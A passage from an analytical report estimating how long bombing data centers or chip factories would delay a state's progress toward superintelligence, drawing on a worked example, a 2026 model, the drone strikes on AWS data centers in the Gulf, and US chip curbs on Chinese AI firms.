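| A new factory for advanced chips | 4 to 5 years | Osirak: 1 to 3 years by the CIA's estimate, but never rebuilt |

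More recent build times for data centers are similar or a little shorter. In late 2026 Epoch AI wrote that the largest were going from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites in Epoch AI's database. The figures may differ because some companies call a site operational when it first draws power for its computers, and others when the chips start working together.

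The fastest known case is much quicker. The AI company xAI built Colossus, a data center with over 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, in 122 days. A government in an emergency might match that if it had the chips, the power and a suitable site. If an attack left the building standing, the owner could also skip much of the construction. Epoch AI's *Data centers buildout speeds* assumes that installing the equipment takes about 150 days after the roof is finished, though this is a rule of thumb and excludes time to clear damage.

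Chip deliveries in late 2026 may take more than half a year, because demand still exceeds supply. A government could get its own orders filled first, but only if it had authority over the chip makers or they were willing to cooperate.

Construction times show how soon a state could recover if its suppliers helped and its enemies left it alone. They are not reliable forecasts, since a shortage of builders does not explain why Osirak and Natanz stayed in ruins.

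### An example with yearly doubling

In an example with invented numbers, a state has 100 units of compute and expects to double that every year. An attack destroys 75 percent, leaving 25 units.

Suppose first that growth is proportional to the computing power that survives, perhaps because the owners buy new chips with income from their old ones. The state has 50 units after one year and is back to 100 after two. It stays two years behind its original plan.

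The state had planned to add 100 units in the first year. If those chips keep arriving and it has somewhere to put them, it would replace the 75 units it lost in less than ten months.

A state that gets back to 100 units is still behind, because without the attack it would have had more than 100 by then. The table shows how long the attack delays each of three possible goals.

| Goal | Time to goal without the attack | Setback if growth depends on survivors | Setback if planned deliveries continue |
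|---|---|---|---|
| 200 units | 1 year | 2 years | 5.5 months |
| 400 units | 2 years | 2 years | 3 months |
| 800 units | 3 years | 2 years | About 7 weeks |

If deliveries follow a plan, the 75 lost units matter less as the total grows, so the same attack sets the state back longer when it is already close to its goal. If growth depends on how much survives, the attack sets the state back two years whatever the goal.

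The state would regain its old level of computing power in about 18 months if growth depended on the computing power that survived, or in about seven months if planned deliveries continued. Both figures assume the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for new chips.

Natanz after Stuxnet was closer to the case with planned deliveries, because the malware broke centrifuges but did not damage the workshops that made them. In June 2025 Israel attacked the workshops too, so Iran could not count on new machines. An attacker who wants a long delay therefore has good reason to target the supply of new chips as well as the data centers.

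### A model of attacks on compute

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how long such attacks would delay the United States or China in reaching superintelligence. It sets a target amount of "effective compute", which combines hardware with better algorithms. If a new algorithm needs half as many chips to do the same job, effective compute doubles. The state reaches the target by adding chips and improving software, and the model compares the dates when it would do so with and without an attack.

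The inputs are forecasts of chip production, estimates of how each country's chips are spread across sites, and a model of how compute speeds up software research. China's share of the world's AI compute starts at about 14 percent and falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack. These shares are reasonably close to Epoch AI's later figure of about 10 percent.

The model then varies what the attacker destroys.

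| Attack | What it destroys | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers alone | 50 to 90 percent of existing compute | Little delay, because new chips soon make up the loss |
| Chip supply alone | The leading factories that make and package advanced chips | A peak delay almost ten times as long, but much less effect if the attack comes late |
| Both together | Existing compute and the chip supply | A similar peak, with more effect from late attacks |
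| Repeated attacks | Both, and then 90 percent of the new compute each month | The longest delays |

The overall estimate of a delay of roughly one to five years is misleading for an attack on data centers alone. If the longest delay from attacking chip factories is at most five years and almost ten times the longest delay from attacking data centers, then attacking only data centers gains little more than six months at best. The worked example gives a similar result when planned deliveries continue.

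In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays superintelligence by no more than three years. By then the state has installed most of the chips it needs, and bombing cannot undo improvements in its software. The model's results also depend on the assumption that AI systems are speeding up AI research by this point. If they are not, software would make up for less of the lost hardware and the delay could be longer.

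A rough calculation suggests that a delay to superintelligence on the order of three years is plausible. Suppose a state's planned compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but repeated attacks hold it to a tenth of that plan. At any time, it would have the compute it had planned to have about two and a half years earlier. Destroying chip factories would lengthen this hardware lag, while progress in software would shorten the delay to superintelligence.

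### Pooling the surviving chips

In the model's most important adjustment, the government gives 90 percent of the surviving compute to its leading lab, which stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research. This almost cancels the delay from attacking both data centers and chip factories. If the attacker hits only the chip supply, the lab may end up with more compute than it would have had without an attack.

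Suppose the leading lab has 20 of a country's 100 units of compute and uses 37 percent of its share to serve customers, which is the model's starting assumption. That leaves 12.6 units for research. An attack destroys 75 percent of all compute in the country, and the government gives the lab 90 percent of the remaining 25 units. The lab now has 22.5 units for research, almost 80 percent more than before. The attacker would have to destroy about 86 percent of the country's compute to keep the lab from gaining research compute.

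In practice the lab would gain less than this. The surviving chips would be of different types and in different companies' buildings, so the lab might not be able to use them together for one large training run. They would be more immediately useful for smaller experiments. The government would also need a strong reason to take the chips, because businesses that depended on them would lose service.

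A government can pool its chips only once. After that, its recovery depends on new supply, so an attack on chip factories could still matter several years later. A government willing to pool compute might also do so before any attack, if it already believed it was in a race. The attack would then not be the cause of the pooling, and the pooled compute should not count as offsetting the damage.

### Would the state keep building?

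In the model, the state spends whatever it takes to keep building on its original schedule, so the estimated delay is too short for any government or industry that would hesitate after an attack.

A pause in construction could set a state back more than the destruction itself. In the worked example, losing 75 units delays the goal of 800 by about seven weeks if planned deliveries continue. If the state also stops building for a year and then resumes the same schedule, the delay grows to more than 13 months, 12 of them from the pause.

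Private companies might well pause construction. According to the model's own notes, investors and insurers would avoid data centers that an enemy might bomb. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. They would then need savings or outside money to keep building at that rate, and an attack would make outside money harder to get.

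The US government could take over the cost of rebuilding. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networks came to 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and a government that regarded superintelligence as vital to national survival could afford that. It would have more trouble finding enough electrical equipment and skilled workers to rebuild the old sites while finishing the new ones, which the attacker could also bomb.

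The model is based on a state as determined as Iraq was after 1981, but with much stronger industry. A government that avoided visible rebuilding, as Iran has, would be delayed for as long as the threat of attack lasted, and the model's upper limits would not apply.

Still, the United States and China have nuclear weapons and stronger defenses than Iran, so they would have less reason to leave their sites in ruins. The assumption that a state builds steadily is more reasonable after a single attack than during repeated ones.

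### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

The best evidence of how long a bombed data center stays out of service comes from the second Iran war. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the UAE run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the damage interrupted banking, payments and other services.

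AWS's forecasts worsened as it learned more about the damage. On 3 March it expected a "prolonged" recovery. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reported that drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month. After an update from AWS on 30 April, Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that full recovery could take nearly half a year.

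*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that on 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore one of its three groups of data centers in the UAE. The damage had also taken its Bahrain region offline. The strikes had damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to put out fires had done further damage in some places. AWS was replacing the infrastructure but gave no completion date. *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (Arab News, 2026) confirms that the affected sites were still offline.

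Most of AWS's customers recovered much sooner than its buildings did. They moved to data centers in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Customers who had stored everything at the one UAE location that AWS could not restore lost their data. An AI developer with copies of its weights elsewhere could also move, but it would need very many suitable chips, and most such chips are already in use.

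The Gulf case probably overstates how long a determined government would take to rebuild. AWS had little reason to hurry, because its customers could use its other data centers and Iran, which was still exchanging fire with the United States in September, might bomb the sites again. Amazon's total capacity could also keep growing while the bombed sites stood idle. The company planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and unveiled a $6 billion data center campus in Louisiana a few weeks before the September announcement.

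For the same reason, a ruined data center shows as little about an AI program's recovery as the ruins of Natanz show about the recovery of Iran's nuclear program. New data centers, at least, are likely to be visible.

These attacks are also a limited test because the facilities served ordinary cloud customers, and no AI project is known to have lost a major training run. Iran threatened a more relevant target, the $30 billion Stargate data center in the UAE, but Clancy and Naugle report that it did not carry out the threat.

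### Losing access to chips

Chinese AI companies offer evidence about a continuing loss of computing power. On 19 November 2026, a US rule began to restrict their use of large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centers, which they had used to get around limits on importing the chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing access.

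If Moonshot worked at half its old pace, the setback would grow for as long as the restriction lasted. The company would be one year behind after two years and two years behind after four. The setback from a single attack would not keep growing this way if deliveries then continued as normal, because new chips would gradually make the original loss less important. A lasting cutoff might therefore delay a company more than destroying most of its chips would.

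This is a forecast from unnamed people familiar with the matter, made a week after the rule took effect. The time between releases is also a crude measure of progress, because a company can release a smaller improvement sooner or wait for a bigger one. The report omits how much of Moonshot's compute is overseas, so readers cannot use it to estimate the delay from losing, say, half of a company's chips.

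Another Chinese company, Z.AI, has already missed its planned November 2026 release of a model called GLM-5.5, but the loss of chips is only part of the reason. One source told The Business Times that the delay was partly due to better American safeguards against distillation, the practice of training a model on answers from a more capable one. The source said the new limits on computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

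China's own chips cannot yet easily fill the gap. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's major AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. One data center doesn't measure all Chinese production.

Better software may make up for some of the lost computing power. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If so, Z.AI got more from a smaller model while its larger one was delayed. Iraq also changed methods after losing Osirak, but took years to get any result.
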